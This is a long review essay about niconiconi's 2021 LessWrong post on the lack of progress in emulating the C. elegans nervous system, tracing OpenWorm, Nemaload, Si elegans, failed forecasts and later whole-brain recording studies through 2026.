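# niconiconi's LessWrong review of stalled C. elegans brain emulation

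## 2011: the worm as a test of brain emulation, and two promises

*Whole Brain Emulation: No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years* was the pseudonymous author niconiconi's first post on LessWrong, an online forum about AI, forecasting and reasoning. It appeared on 1 October 2021 and is about *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long whose nervous system has 302 neurons. In 2011 two projects set out to reproduce that nervous system in a computer, and the head of one expected to finish within three years. niconiconi wanted to know why nobody had done it, and in a later comment described the post as a review of the research and a request for information from insiders. niconiconi had come across the effort on Wikipedia years earlier, remembered it at the beginning of 2020, and found it apparently stuck "without clear reasons".

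### The worm and its wiring

Whole brain emulation means simulating a nervous system on a computer in enough detail that the model behaves like the original. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, wrote a long roadmap for emulating human brains, and the economist Robin Hanson thought emulation was the most likely route to artificial intelligence. But a human brain has roughly a hundred billion neurons, and in 2011 nobody could scan a brain in the necessary detail or run the resulting model. That made the field's progress hard to judge, but the worm's nervous system looked small enough to emulate in full.

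A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and passes signals on. Most of these signals cross synapses, the junctions where one neuron releases a chemical onto another, though electrical junctions also join some neurons directly. A signal can excite the receiving neuron or inhibit it. Modellers often reduce each connection to one number, its weight, which is positive for excitation, negative for inhibition, and larger in magnitude for a stronger effect. In the simplest models, a neuron adds up the weights of its active inputs and fires if the total passes a threshold.

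Real worm neurons are more complicated. *The Si elegans project* (Petrushin, Ferrara and Blau, 2016) notes that biologists were still debating whether the signals that drive the worm's muscles are all-or-nothing pulses or smoothly graded voltages. Neurons also release substances that reach other cells without passing through any mapped connection, a process called extrasynaptic signalling.

A connectome is the map of which neurons connect to which. John White and colleagues published a nearly complete one for the worm in 1986, pieced together from electron microscope images. It doesn't include the connections' weights or the neurons' thresholds, which also determine what a circuit does. In a toy example, neurons A and B both connect to C, which has a threshold of 0.5. If both weights are +1, C fires whenever A or B does. If B's weight is −1 instead, C fires only when A is active and B is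 silent, even though the connectome is the same.

Still, no other animal was so well documented. A hermaphrodite worm has exactly 959 cells, its neurons fall into 118 named classes, and since hermaphrodites fertilise themselves, one worm is nearly a clone of the next. Biologists had finished sequencing the genome in 1998. Computers had been fast enough to run 302 model neurons since about the time of the 1986 map, so slow machines could not explain a failure. Shawn Xu of the University of Michigan said in Scientific American's *The Connectome Debate* that nearly every study of the worm's behaviour had benefited from the map. But in the same article, Scott Emmons of the Albert Einstein College of Medicine said that beyond quick reflexes, the pathways form networks that nobody can interpret just by looking.

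People used "simulation" for two different goals. A generic simulation models a typical worm, with parameters that do not come from any one animal. An upload emulates one particular worm, including whatever it has learned. Even a generic simulation, the easier goal, is hard to do properly. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* gives a reasonable standard: a simulated worm on simulated agar should behave like a real worm on real agar, respond the same way to a poke or a flash of light, and keep doing so without accumulating errors.

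### Kaufman's survey

In October 2011 a LessWrong member, Jeff Kaufman, looked for anything that met such a standard. In his post, *Whole Brain Emulation: Looking At Progress On C. elgans* (2011), he asked whether somebody should have uploaded a worm by then, given that the map was 25 years old. He found work on separate circuits and behaviours, but only three projects that had tried to assemble a complete simulation. On 2 November he published a reorganised version on his own blog, *Whole Brain Emulation and Nematodes* (2011), with more about how far each project had got.

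The first was NemaSys, which researchers at the University of Oregon proposed around 1997. They planned to model the body, all the senses, and every neuron and junction, using whatever anatomical and physiological data existed. Kaufman could not find a paper on the simulation or tell whether anyone had funded it. Petrushin and colleagues credit the Oregon researchers with a narrower result, which was to work out the simple rules a worm uses to sense whether a chemical is getting stronger or weaker and then adapt those rules to steer a robot by light. Douglas_Knight, a commenter on Kaufman's post, doubted that this was emulation, since the Oregon papers seemed to treat the brain as a black box and make no use of the connectome.

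In 1998 researchers at Sony, Keio University and the University of Maryland launched the Perfect C. elegans Project. Their only report, Kitano and colleagues' *The perfect C. elegans project* (1998), argued that biologists had collected enough data to justify synthetic models of the animal. The researchers hoped eventually to model its whole cellular structure and function, including its genes. At that point they had a Java program for visualising the embryo's growth, with cells that divided and pushed against one another, along with some neural connections and the worm's response to temperature.

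The Virtual C. elegans Project, which researchers at Hiroshima and Osaka universities began around 2004, came closest to reproducing behaviour. The researchers modelled a body with muscles and a circuit of neural oscillators that made it move rhythmically, much as real worms and some mutants do. When they simulated a gentle poke on the head, the model backed away, as a real worm does.

The Hiroshima researchers had no measurements of the worm's connection weights, so they used a genetic algorithm to find weights that would work. The algorithm starts with many candidate sets of weights, runs the simulated worm with each, scores the response, and makes the next batch by mixing and slightly altering the best scorers. After enough rounds, the simulated worm backs away in response to the stimulus. Kaufman called this step "kind of cheating", which seems fair if the aim is emulation. In a network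 with thousands of connections, a great many sets of weights would produce the same reflex, and there is no reason to think the search found the worm's own. (A later model of the worm's motor circuits, also trained with genetic algorithms, had 3,680 weights.) The result was a generic simulation of a few movements that could not be relied on to respond correctly to stimuli outside its training.

Kaufman started his search optimistic and ended it thinking that human brain emulation was probably hundreds of years away. He saw a pattern of groups at different universities "trying for a while, and then moving on", using guesswork or genetic algorithms to fill in whatever they had not measured.

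### Two new plans

Two people who were already trying again turned up in the comments.

Stephen Larson coordinated OpenWorm, an open-source project to simulate the entire worm. His plan started from anatomy, and the group had just published a structural model of all 302 neurons in NeuroML, a standard format that lets modellers divide each neuron into compartments with their own electrical properties. Next they would add the connectome and as much as they could find about how the cells behave electrically. The plan also included a simulated body. Andrey Palyanov had started a mechanical model of the worm called CyberElegans in 2007, according to OpenWorm's own history, and was now replacing its rigid parts with soft ones.

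Larson wanted to use the worm's simulated body as a "read out" for the neurons. If the neurons are doing roughly the right things, the muscles contract in the right order and the worm crawls. Otherwise, the error is easy to see. This test requires a reasonably accurate model of the body. Kaufman noted that some earlier models had equal friction at every point, so their worms could not have crawled normally whatever the neurons did, and two papers from 2009 and 2010 had only recently proposed better models.

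David Dalrymple, then at MIT, thought anatomy was the wrong place to start. He wrote that a connectome is like a circuit schematic with all the component symbols removed and only the wires left. Such a drawing shows which points are connected, but not whether a resistor or a transistor belongs between them. His project was later named Nemaload, for "nematode upload".

So Dalrymple proposed to measure the components in a living animal. The experimenter would excite or silence one neuron, record how the rest of the network responds, and repeat this thousands of times with different neurons, using a statistical model updated with each result to choose the next perturbation. A single trial is ambiguous. If neuron C becomes active after the experimenter excites neuron A, A may excite C directly or through a third neuron, B. Perturbing B separately helps to distinguish these possibilities.

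Optogenetics had just made this conceivable. Experimenters genetically alter neurons so that light can switch them on or off. They can also watch the network respond through calcium imaging, which uses a protein that glows when calcium enters an active neuron. In Dalrymple's project, as Petrushin and colleagues describe it, researchers would first engineer strains of worm with both the light switches and the glowing sensors, then record single neurons while the worms moved freely. Next, they would perturb neurons one at a time with laser light aimed by a custom-built holographic system. Finally, they would build a model of the worm behaving in a simulated environment.

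Dalrymple listed the worm's advantages for this work: it is transparent, nearly clonal and easy to modify genetically. He also listed its drawbacks: its cylindrical body bends light like a lens, its neurons lie at different depths, and its nervous system has little symmetry to exploit. He thought "suitably clever optical and computational tricks" would deal with these.

Kaufman concluded from the schematic argument that even a complete electron microscope scan of a human brain, at five-nanometre resolution, might not contain enough information to emulate the person. Dalrymple partly agreed. He answered that such a scan contains far more than a connectome, and that the shape of a synapse or the spread of some stain might turn out to predict how the synapse behaves. But nobody yet knew which parameters mattered, even in the worm.

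### Whether the worm was the right animal

Ken Hayworth, a neuroscientist who worked on brain scanning and was interested in emulation, doubted that anyone should begin with the worm. When Kaufman wrote to him, Hayworth passed on the opinion of David Hall, one of the scientists who had collected the original connectome data. Hall advised against spending time on simulations based on the physiological data for the worm's neurons and synapses, because those data were so limited. Nobody even knew whether many of the synapses were excitatory or inhibitory. Hayworth suggested the retina instead. Neuroscientists already had quite good models of how it works, and in some well-studied tissue they could tell what a synapse does from its appearance. He thought a well-characterised piece of mammalian brain might be far easier to emulate than the whole worm, despite being bigger.

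Larson disagreed and challenged Hayworth to name a piece of mammalian brain known in even a fraction of the worm's detail. The retina had no connectome at the time, and specialists still argued over its cell types. Producing a particular mutant mouse took months, while a worm biologist could switch off a gene by feeding worms the right RNA. A simulation also needs known inputs and outputs, which are far easier to control in a whole worm than in tissue cut from a larger brain.

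Larson also argued that a simulation would be useful even without the missing signs, which he called "known unknowns". A modeller could run it with provisional values and put in the real ones later. Building the framework first would show which data were missing and give experimenters a reason to collect them. He complained that laboratories were gathering worm data with no common model in mind.

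Larson and Hayworth were partly addressing different subjects. Most of Larson's list concerns anatomy and genetics, where the worm did have a lead, while Hayworth's objection was about physiology. Larson agreed that the signs were missing, and said that methods for reading them existed but government agencies had little interest in paying for them. His case for building the framework early is good, but it depends on someone supplying the measurements. OpenWorm's plan did not include making them, but Dalrymple's did.

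### Dalrymple's forecasts

Dalrymple also put dates on his plan. He called himself a disciple of Ray Kurzweil, the futurist known for early dates, and expected to be "finished with C. elegans in 2-3 years". He would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem were still open in 2020. Another member, gwern, asked for statements precise enough to enter on Bellroy's *PredictionBook*, a website where people recorded predictions with a stated confidence and later checked how often they had been right. Dalrymple gave two:

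- a complete functional simulation of the worm's nervous system will exist on 8 June 2014 (76% confidence)
- such a simulation will exist on 1 January 2020 (99.8% confidence)

Together, the two forecasts imply that if the first deadline passed without a simulation, there was less than a 1% chance (0.2 divided by 24) that the next five and a half years would also pass without one. Anyone's simulation would have counted, not just one from Dalrymple's own laboratory.

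Other members immediately objected. JoshuaZ argued that 0.2% was hardly enough to cover the chance of a disaster halting science before 2020, let alone ordinary delays, and suspected the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take. Dalrymple replied that he had assigned 0.04% to an event that disrupted neuroscience and 0.16% to the worm being so hard that it took eight years. He "totally" accepted that this was the planning fallacy, but said knowing about it did not make it go away. Paul Crowley asked to bet against him at his stated odds. shminux thought new doctoral students were generally far too optimistic and gave a 90% chance that there would be no emulation by 2015.

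gwern's worry was about the wording. Who would decide whether a simulation was "complete" or "functional"? Dalrymple answered that boiling a goal down to an objective test can take months, and that for his own purposes he already had one: whether the result felt satisfying to him. That may do for steering a project. It would have been a poor way to settle a close call, though none came.

In 2021 niconiconi wrote that, disappointingly, nobody had recorded these statements on PredictionBook. This appears to be a mistake. In the 2011 thread, gwern replied to Dalrymple with links to two PredictionBook entries, numbers 4123 and 4124, and Mati_Roy later commented that both had been judged wrong. The thread is second-hand evidence for what the entries contained, but gwern posted the links expressly as a record of Dalrymple's two statements. The first miss was unremarkable for a forecast made at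 76%, but Dalrymple had put the chance of being wrong on the second at one in five hundred.

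## October 2021: what niconiconi found and how the post explained the stall

The first version of niconiconi's *Whole Brain Emulation* reported that both of the 2011 projects had stalled and that neither had produced a simulation that behaved like a worm. niconiconi retold Kaufman's survey, quoted Dalrymple's forecasts, and ended with Kaufman's pessimistic 2011 estimate for human emulation and the question of what had gone wrong. niconiconi answered that question later, in three updates.

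The evidence in that first version was thin. For OpenWorm, it was mostly Stephen Larson's 2015 remark to CNN that the project was "only 20 to 30 percent" of the way to where it needed to be. For Dalrymple's project, Nemaload, niconiconi had looked for a breakthrough and found none, and noted that Dalrymple left in 2012. Two other sources give later end dates for Nemaload, and neither reports that it produced an emulation. OpenWorm's history of the field dates it from September 2011 to October 2013, while Petrushin and colleagues date it to 2012–2014 and report that its activities then merged with OpenWorm.

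### OpenWorm before and after the post

Larson's percentage comes from CNN's *Scientists upload a worm's mind into a Lego robot* (2015), a story about a robot that ran software modelled on the worm's nervous system. He said that his group had the right number of neurons and had connected them roughly as they are in the animal, but had left out a lot and made many assumptions. By then the group had narrowed its work to about a third of the neurons, the ones it needed for visible behaviour. Larson did not define 100%, so the figure is an insider's impression and can't be used to measure progress.

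niconiconi wrote that OpenWorm seemed to have been in "development hell" ever since. That was unfair to the people working on it, since OpenWorm lists five articles from September 2018 alone, on subjects such as body physics and software for building neural models. But it was about right as a description of the result. In June 2021, less than four months before the post, Gleeson, Alicea and colleagues (2021), in *The OpenWorm Project*, presented the state of the work to the main conference of worm biologists. Their first milestone was a worm that crawls because realistic neurons and muscle cells make it crawl. They had released a prototype and were comparing it with recordings of real animals. They also showed a simulated worm crossing a wet surface at 0.1 to 0.3 millimetres per second, which is about the real speed. In that run, though, the modellers had generated the muscle contractions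 artificially, as sine waves travelling down the body. By the "read out" test that Larson proposed in 2011, this is good evidence for the body model and no evidence at all about the neurons. Feedback from the senses was still on the list of future work.

Another commenter on niconiconi's post, delton137, also described a body model that could wriggle, and pointed readers to a workshop on the worm held on 20 June by the Carboncopies Foundation (2021), a non-profit that promotes brain emulation. Larson took part. Peter McCluskey, who also commented, thought that OpenWorm's goals had always been wider than emulation. OpenWorm's published plans support this. The group wants to simulate all 959 cells of the adult, more than two thirds of which are not neurons, including the intestine and the reproductive system, and it hopes to reproduce behaviours such as egg-laying. OpenWorm was therefore a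 poor test of how fast a group working only on the nervous system could progress.

Five years after the post, the simulation has the same basic gap. OpenWorm's modelling roadmap (2026) describes a working program in which 302 neurons drive 95 muscles but receive no feedback from the body. The program models all 302 neurons as identical, in effect filling every gap in Dalrymple's circuit schematic with the same component symbol. A neuron's electrical behaviour depends on its ion channels, the pores that let charged particles through its membrane, and OpenWorm gives every neuron the same four generic kinds, borrowed from work on worm muscle.

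The run that the roadmap describes covers 15 milliseconds of simulated time. OpenWorm reports that the simulated worm's speed, body curvature and wave frequency are within 15% of those of real worms, but also that its software for checking this automatically is broken. A worm crawling at 0.3 millimetres per second moves less than a two-hundredth of its length in 15 milliseconds, so the comparison presumably rests on longer runs. OpenWorm has published a film of one longer run, which covers five simulated seconds.

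The roadmap's next phase would restore the automatic checks. OpenWorm meant to finish it by mid-June 2026 and still marks it as "Proposed". After that, OpenWorm planned to replace the identical neurons with 128 distinct classes by September and add a sense of touch by December.

OpenWorm has never had much money. It raised $121,000 through the crowdfunding site Kickstarter in 2014. Its largest single gift came in 2026, when John White, who had published the original connectome, donated his share of a scientific prize. Larson (2026), in *John White donates his Wiley Prize share to OpenWorm*, said the gift would pay for updating an online anatomy browser and for student travel.

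### Weights, thresholds and learning

niconiconi's first update drew its explanation from an older post by Kaufman, *We Haven't Uploaded Worms* (2014), which he had published on Christmas Day under his username, jefftk. Kaufman was answering news stories about the toy robot, one of which had told readers that scientists had managed to upload a roundworm. He gave two reasons why they hadn't. Nobody knew how to read the weights and thresholds from a real worm, and all the existing simulations kept their weights fixed, whereas real worms learn.

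An example shows how much the first gap matters. Two hypothetical worms have identical wiring, and each has a neuron with a threshold of 0.4 and two inputs, one excitatory and one inhibitory. Both inputs are active, each with a value of 1.

- In the first worm the weights are 0.8 and −0.3. They sum to 0.5, which is above the threshold, so the neuron fires.
- In the second worm the weights are 0.3 and −0.8. They sum to −0.5, so the neuron stays silent.

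The two worms have the same connectome and the same signs, so a modeller who knew which synapses excite and which inhibit still couldn't tell them apart. David Hall had complained in 2011 that this information was missing. Thresholds matter in the same way. If the first worm's threshold were 0.6 instead of 0.4, its neuron would stay silent too.

The two worms could also be a single worm before and after it learned something. In Kaufman's example, a worm learns that a certain temperature means food and then seeks out that temperature. It grows no new neurons or connections as it learns, so Kaufman inferred that it must be changing its weights. niconiconi added that nobody knew how a living worm changes them. The best anyone could do was a generic simulation, which niconiconi dismissed as "merely a boring artificial neural network".

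Kaufman's inference about learning was a little hasty, because a neuron might also change its threshold or respond differently to the chemicals around it. Readers raised a related objection in the comments on *We Haven't Uploaded Worms*. One doubted that a single number could describe a synapse and thought extrasynaptic signals such as neuropeptides probably mattered too. Kaufman agreed that weights were probably not enough, but said they were almost certainly necessary and nobody could read them. That seems right, so his list of missing data was a minimum.

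Another reader asked why researchers couldn't work out the weights by watching the neurons fire. The answer in the thread was that most experimenters were testing particular hypotheses, and nobody was systematically measuring every connection at once. Even a complete recording would not separate cause from correlation, which was why Dalrymple had wanted to switch neurons on and off.

### The robot with weights of +1 and −1

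Timothy Busbice, a co-founder of OpenWorm, built the robot that caused the headlines. A sonar sensor stood in for the neurons in the worm's nose, and the motor neurons on the worm's left and right sides controlled the robot's left and right motors. CNN reported that the robot approached obstacles and backed away from them much as a worm does, though no one had programmed those responses.

The Hiroshima researchers had searched for weights that gave a realistic response, but as far as Kaufman could tell from Busbice's write-up, Busbice had set every excitatory connection to +1 and every inhibitory one to −1. Kaufman couldn't see how Busbice knew which connections were excitatory and which were inhibitory. He guessed that Busbice had taken the signs from the Hiroshima model, where they were whatever had worked.

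Under this scheme, both neurons in the two-worm example would receive 1 − 1 = 0 and stay silent, which would be right for the second worm but wrong for the first.

A commenter on Kaufman's post thought Busbice had been lucky that the robot behaved at all like a worm, and compared it to a Braitenberg vehicle. These very simple machines, described by the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg, can seem to seek or avoid things even though their sensors connect more or less directly to their wheels. A robot on two driven wheels can do little except go forward, turn and reverse, so a passing resemblance to a worm is weak evidence that its network works like a worm's. Larson told CNN that the robot was a contributor's "left-field" suggestion and that something rigid on wheels fell short of reproducing the animal's anatomy.

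### Kaufman's test for an upload

Kaufman also proposed an experiment that would count as real progress. Researchers would train two groups of worms to respond differently to the same stimulus, scan worms from both groups, and build a simulation from each scan. If each simulation responded to the stimulus the way its group had been trained to, the scans must have captured something that the worms had learned.

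This is a much harder test than backing away from a poke. A generic simulation would respond the same way for every group, so it could match one at most. To match the others, the modellers would have to take the difference from the scans. They could still cheat by tuning each copy until it gave the answer they wanted, so it would be sensible not to tell them which training each worm had received. Kaufman did not mention this precaution.

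Passing the test would not prove that the whole nervous system had been copied correctly, because a copy might reproduce one learned preference and get everything else wrong. Kaufman claimed only that a pass would be "good progress", and he also wanted a demonstration that the simulated worms could learn in a similar way themselves.

Some years later, a reader asked under the same post whether anything had changed. Kaufman had found a 2019 paper on why nobody had yet simulated a whole brain, but no new worm emulation. He thought the field was "still stuck on both" reading the weights and understanding how they change.

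### Recording technology and money

niconiconi ended the first update with a broader conclusion than Kaufman's: the technology for recording from living worms was undeveloped, and the funding wasn't there. The claim about technology was wrong as written. OpenWorm's history records that a team from MIT had found a way to view all of the worm's neurons at once by May 2014. Petrushin and colleagues, writing in 2016, could already cite whole-brain recordings from worms that were moving freely. Researchers still had no way to get from such recordings to a full set of weights, which was Kaufman's narrower point.

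The evidence about money was one sentence Dalrymple had written on Quora, a question-and-answer site, saying that with a million dollars of seed funding he wouldn't have had to cancel the project when he did. This is useful testimony about one project, but it is a founder's guess about what more money would have changed.

niconiconi's second update quoted a LessWrong account by someone who had attended a 2020 workshop run by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. The attendee described a talk by somebody who had tried and failed to simulate the worm's brain. According to the attendee, the speaker believed that the necessary technology was possible in theory but that nobody was interested enough to develop it. niconiconi presented this as a talk by Dalrymple. That is plausible, since few people fit the description, but the quoted passage doesn't include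 the speaker's name and niconiconi gave no other grounds for the identification. The attendee was also unsure of having understood the technical part.

In the third update, niconiconi corrected the tone of the other two. Within a week of publication, several insiders had replied, including Dalrymple, who gave his own account of why the field had been short of people and money. niconiconi linked to the replies and to a list of recent research, and noted that things were getting better, though the words "No Progress" stayed in the title.

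### What the survey missed

niconiconi later admitted that the original research was incomplete. It had missed both Kaufman's 2014 post and the 2020 account of the workshop, although both were on LessWrong itself. A bigger omission, which the updates did not repair, was Si elegans, a European project that began in 2013 with much the same ambition as OpenWorm.

The project aimed to rebuild the worm's nervous system in hardware. According to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, it was to run for three years and produce a system that "accurately mimics" the worm, with realistic behaviour emerging as the system interacted with a simulated environment. The Italian Institute of Technology in Genoa coordinated the work. The engineers used 329 field-programmable gate arrays, which are chips whose circuits a user can rearrange after manufacture. Each of the 302 neurons had its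 own chip, and the other 27 chips simulated muscles. The chips could all compute at the same time, whereas an ordinary processor would have had to work through the neurons in turn.

The designers first wanted the artificial neurons to communicate by light. A firing neuron would switch on a lamp, and a patterned mask would let the light reach only the detectors of connected neurons. The final design replaced the masks with tiny movable mirrors so that researchers could change the connections. Petrushin and colleagues report that the mirror system was so complex and expensive that the team used it for only the 20 neurons that control the worm's feeding organ. Another 279 exchanged signals over ordinary network cable. The team left out the remaining three, which have few or no known synapses.

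Costalago-Meruelo, Machado and colleagues (2018), in *Emulation of chemical stimulus triggered head movement in the C. elegans nematode*, reported what the platform could do. They modelled the circuit from two salt-sensing neurons to the neck muscles. They took the wiring from the connectome but had no measurements of the synapses' strengths or signs, so they too used an evolutionary search. A candidate network gained a point when current reached the correct muscles and lost one when it didn't. After 1,000 rounds, the virtual worm turned its head towards salt on either side.

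The researchers had built much of that result in by hand. They assumed that the left sensory neuron detects salt to the left and the right one salt to the right. In a real worm, one of the pair responds to rises in concentration and the other to both rises and falls. All the model neurons fired in sharp pulses, which real worm neurons are thought not to do. The circuit moved only the head and neck, so they added a separate formula that sent a wave of contraction down the body to make the worm crawl, much as OpenWorm did. They acknowledged that the search might not have found the animal's own parameters. They called getting realistic behaviour out of the full connectome, even for one stimulus, "a herculean task" that nobody had achieved.

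Si elegans therefore supports niconiconi's finding, and it is better evidence for Kaufman's diagnosis than anything in the post. Its engineers had a chip for every neuron but still had to guess the weights, as the Hiroshima researchers had more than a decade earlier. The project also complicates the claim about funding, because worm simulation did attract money in those years. The contributions listed on CORDIS total about €2.7 million, well over twice what Dalrymple said he had needed. That money paid for hardware and software, but not for any of the measurements Dalrymple had wanted to make.

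### Reception

The post did very well for a first post by an unknown author. It gained a hundred upvotes within days, LessWrong's editors later featured it on the site's front page, and some local groups used it as reading for their meetings. It then entered the 2021 Review, in which members vote on the best posts of that year. According to *Voting Results for the 2021 Review*, 238 people voted, and niconiconi's post came 46th of the 149 in the final ranking (number 45 in a list that starts from 0). *Prizes for the 2021 Review* gave it an honourable mention, worth $100.

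A member called jp reviewed the post warmly, and thought that the first version was good and that it became great once niconiconi revised it in light of new information. jp would have given it +9 as an example of what LessWrong needed more of, but only +1 for a place in the Review's printed books, which were better suited to general advice on reasoning. jp considered settling on +4.

niconiconi replied in 2023, apparently with this review in mind, that the post was never meant as an exercise in forecasting, and that as a request for information it had worked. The reply contains a slip, since niconiconi thanked "jefftk" as the leader of one of the projects when the project leader who answered was Dalrymple. niconiconi also wrote that they would have researched the first version more patiently had they known how many people would read it.

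## 2021 to 2026: why the work had stopped, and what has been measured since

David Dalrymple replied to niconiconi in the comments on 5 and 6 October 2021. He said he had been overconfident about how easy Nemaload would be, and even more overconfident that somebody would carry it on. Money had also been a problem, because the whole project needed about $1 million and he had raised only about $10,000 from Google co-founder Larry Page and about $100,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. He had stopped with roughly a ninth of his budget, which fits his earlier remark on Quora.

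### Why nobody took over

One obvious candidate to continue was Ed Boyden, an MIT neuroscientist who had helped to develop optogenetics. Dalrymple couldn't say for sure why Boyden and others had not put students onto something like Nemaload, since he was no longer involved by then. His best explanation was that the project made little sense for anyone who wanted an academic career. He gave three conditions that make a life-science project worth an academic's full-time effort, and thought Nemaload did badly on all of them:

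- It should need an advance in only one narrow specialty, the academic's own. Nemaload needed advances in several at once, including worm genetics, optics, computer vision and mathematical modelling.
- It should be very likely to explain something about nature, or at least to produce a tool that other laboratories want. A successful upload would mostly have confirmed that an animal's nervous system stores what it has learned, which biologists already believed. Half an upload would have been worth even less.
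- It should have a plausible connection to a major disease, because that is what most funders pay for. It is hard to make that case for a worm in a computer.

Dalrymple thought the first problem had eased since about 2018, and that a determined researcher could get around part of the second. This is one person's account of why his own project failed, but it is more specific than niconiconi's "the funding simply isn't there". It would also explain why Si elegans could raise millions for engineering while nobody paid for the measurements. The field is still small; *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

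### Three technical objections

Other commenters thought niconiconi had misdescribed the problem. J Thomas Moros complained that the post conflated simulating a worm with uploading one. Moros expected a generic simulation to come first, because it doesn't require reading values from a particular animal. On this view, Kaufman's point about reading weights explains why there are no uploads, but not why there is no good generic simulation.

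barak doubted, as one of Kaufman's readers had, that a single number can describe a synapse. Even if the worm learns nothing, the effect of a synapse depends on what it has been doing recently and on the chemicals around it. barak suspected that this could be worse in the worm than in a mammal, because evolution has had to pack so much into so few cells.

slugbait93 raised a problem with averages, citing a modelling study of single neurons. Experimenters usually measure different parameters in different animals and then build a model from the mean values, but the result can behave like none of the animals. Suppose a signal has to pass through two connections in a row, and each multiplies it by some factor. In one worm the factors are 4 and 0.25, and in another they are 0.25 and 4. Both worms pass the signal on at its original strength, since 4 × 0.25 = 1. The average worm has a factor of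 2.125 at each connection and makes the signal about 4.5 times stronger.

This objection makes Moros's ordering less certain. If averaging can't yield the parameters of a typical worm, a working model might be easier to build from one thoroughly measured animal than from a composite of many.

### The experiment Dalrymple was waiting for

Dalrymple wrote in 2021 that he had found no publication that combined whole-brain imaging with controlled stimulation of single cells, a combination he believed was necessary for working out a functional model. In 2023, Andrew Leifer's group at Princeton published one, *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues). The group stimulated neurons throughout the worm's head, one at a time, and recorded how the others responded.

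They engineered a strain in which every neuron carried a light-activated switch, a calcium sensor and coloured markers identifying it. They immobilised each worm but kept it awake. They aimed a neuron-sized laser spot at one cell for a fraction of a second, recorded the whole head, and moved to another cell after 30 seconds, choosing mostly at random. They recorded 113 worms for up to 40 minutes each, allowing at most about 9,000 stimulations.

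The recordings covered 186 of the 188 neurons in the head and 23,433 pairs of a stimulated neuron and a recorded one, about two thirds of all possible pairs. A preliminary abstract quoted under niconiconi's post had given 10,438. Only 1,310 pairs, or 6%, passed a strict statistical test for a reliable response. The results for many of the others were inconclusive, so those pairs may still be connected. About 11% of the reliable responses were inhibitory, which is probably an underestimate because inhibition is visible only in a neuron that is already active.

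The group then tested how well the connectome predicted these responses. A synapse count describes only the direct connection between two neurons, but real signals also travel through other neurons. So they built a simulation from the wiring, with weights based on synapse counts and signs estimated from gene expression, stimulated its neurons one by one, and compared the results with the measured responses. Pairs with a large predicted response tended to have a larger measured one. But across all pairs, the simulation's predictions were less accurate than predicting the average response every time (R² was below zero, where 1 would be perfect).

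Bad guesses about weights and signs could have caused this, so they also used a computer to find the weights and signs that best fitted the measurements, without adding connections to the map. The agreement improved but remained poor. Either the model's other assumptions were wrong or signals were travelling outside the mapped connections.

Randi and colleagues found good evidence of the second. They repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that can't properly release neuropeptides and some other extrasynaptic signals. The mutants had fewer reliable responses, and these agreed somewhat better with the wiring. The effect was clear in a neuron called RID, which has only a few weak outgoing connections. Stimulating it in normal worms strongly activated three types of neuron that it doesn't directly connect to, but in the mutants those responses shrank or disappeared. A wider search found 53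 pairs of neurons that seemed to communicate only through extrasynaptic signals, some of them within a second. Biologists had mostly thought of neuropeptides as acting more slowly, by adjusting how excitable a neuron is.

For the same reason, a modeller who infers the sign of a connection from a single transmitter can get it wrong. The temperature-sensing neuron AFD can inhibit its partner AIY with glutamate, but its overall effect on AIY is excitatory because it also releases a peptide.

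Finally, the group tried to predict which neurons tend to be active together when nobody stimulates them. Synapse counts predicted this poorly, and the wiring-based simulation did somewhat better. The best predictions came from a simulation built directly from the measured responses, particularly when the group drove it through a chosen set of six neurons. This simulation used the kernel the group had calculated for each pair of neurons, which describes how a brief burst of activity in the first neuron changes the second over the following seconds.

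This supports Dalrymple's 2011 argument that a wiring diagram without its components is not enough, but it doesn't deliver the emulation he expected from such data. The atlas records the total effect of one neuron on another by all routes, so it does not contain the weights of individual connections. Randi and colleagues think inferring those weights might take cleaner recordings than theirs. They never stimulated two neurons together, which they would need to do to learn how inputs combine. Some responses varied from trial to trial in size, timing and even sign.

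The worms also carried so many added genes that they crawled at 0.02 millimetres per second after the drug treatment the experiment requires, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms. The atlas pools responses from 113 individuals, with some neuron pairs measured once and others up to 59 times, so slugbait93's objection applies to it, and it can't show what any one worm had learned.

Modellers can now check their work against Leifer's atlas. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) describes a simulation of a core set of neurons involved in moving forwards and backwards. Its developers stimulated the model neurons one at a time and compared the results with the corresponding part of the atlas.

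### Recordings from moving worms

Dalrymple had wanted to work with worms that were free to move, which Leifer's were not. Steven Flavell's laboratory at MIT supplied data from freely moving worms in the same year. Atanas, Kim and colleagues (*Brain-wide representations of behavior spanning multiple timescales and states in C. elegans*, 2023) recorded more than 60 crawling worms with a microscope that followed the animal's head, and identified the individual neurons in 40 of the recordings. In a first set of 14 animals, they recorded the activity of about 143 head neurons per worm for 16 minutes, along with each worm's speed, posture, head-bending and feeding.

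For each neuron, they fitted a model that predicts its activity from the worm's current and recent behaviour. The model combines speed, head curvature and feeding rate, lets their effects differ between forward and backward movement, and gives older behaviour less influence. For some neurons that influence halved in under a second, and for others it took half a minute. On average, 83 of the 143 neurons had a significant relationship with at least one behaviour.

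About 30% of the neurons changed how they related to behaviour when the worm's state changed, as barak's objection would lead us to expect. Any emulation with fixed parameters would have difficulty reproducing this.

The model predicts neural activity from behaviour, though, and an emulation has to produce behaviour from neural activity. A neuron that is active whenever the worm reverses might be causing the reversal, or might just be receiving signals about it from elsewhere in the body. Atanas and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity. They stimulated no neurons, so their recordings can't show which explanation is right.

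### BAAIWorm: a brain and a body together

In December 2024 Lei Ma and colleagues published BAAIWorm, an open-source model that joins a detailed nervous system to a soft body in a simulated fluid. Its developers wanted to simulate a feedback loop that OpenWorm still lacks, in which the worm senses how much food is nearby, its neurons respond, its muscles contract, and the movement changes what it senses next. They reported that the model reproduced the zigzag path of a real worm approaching food.

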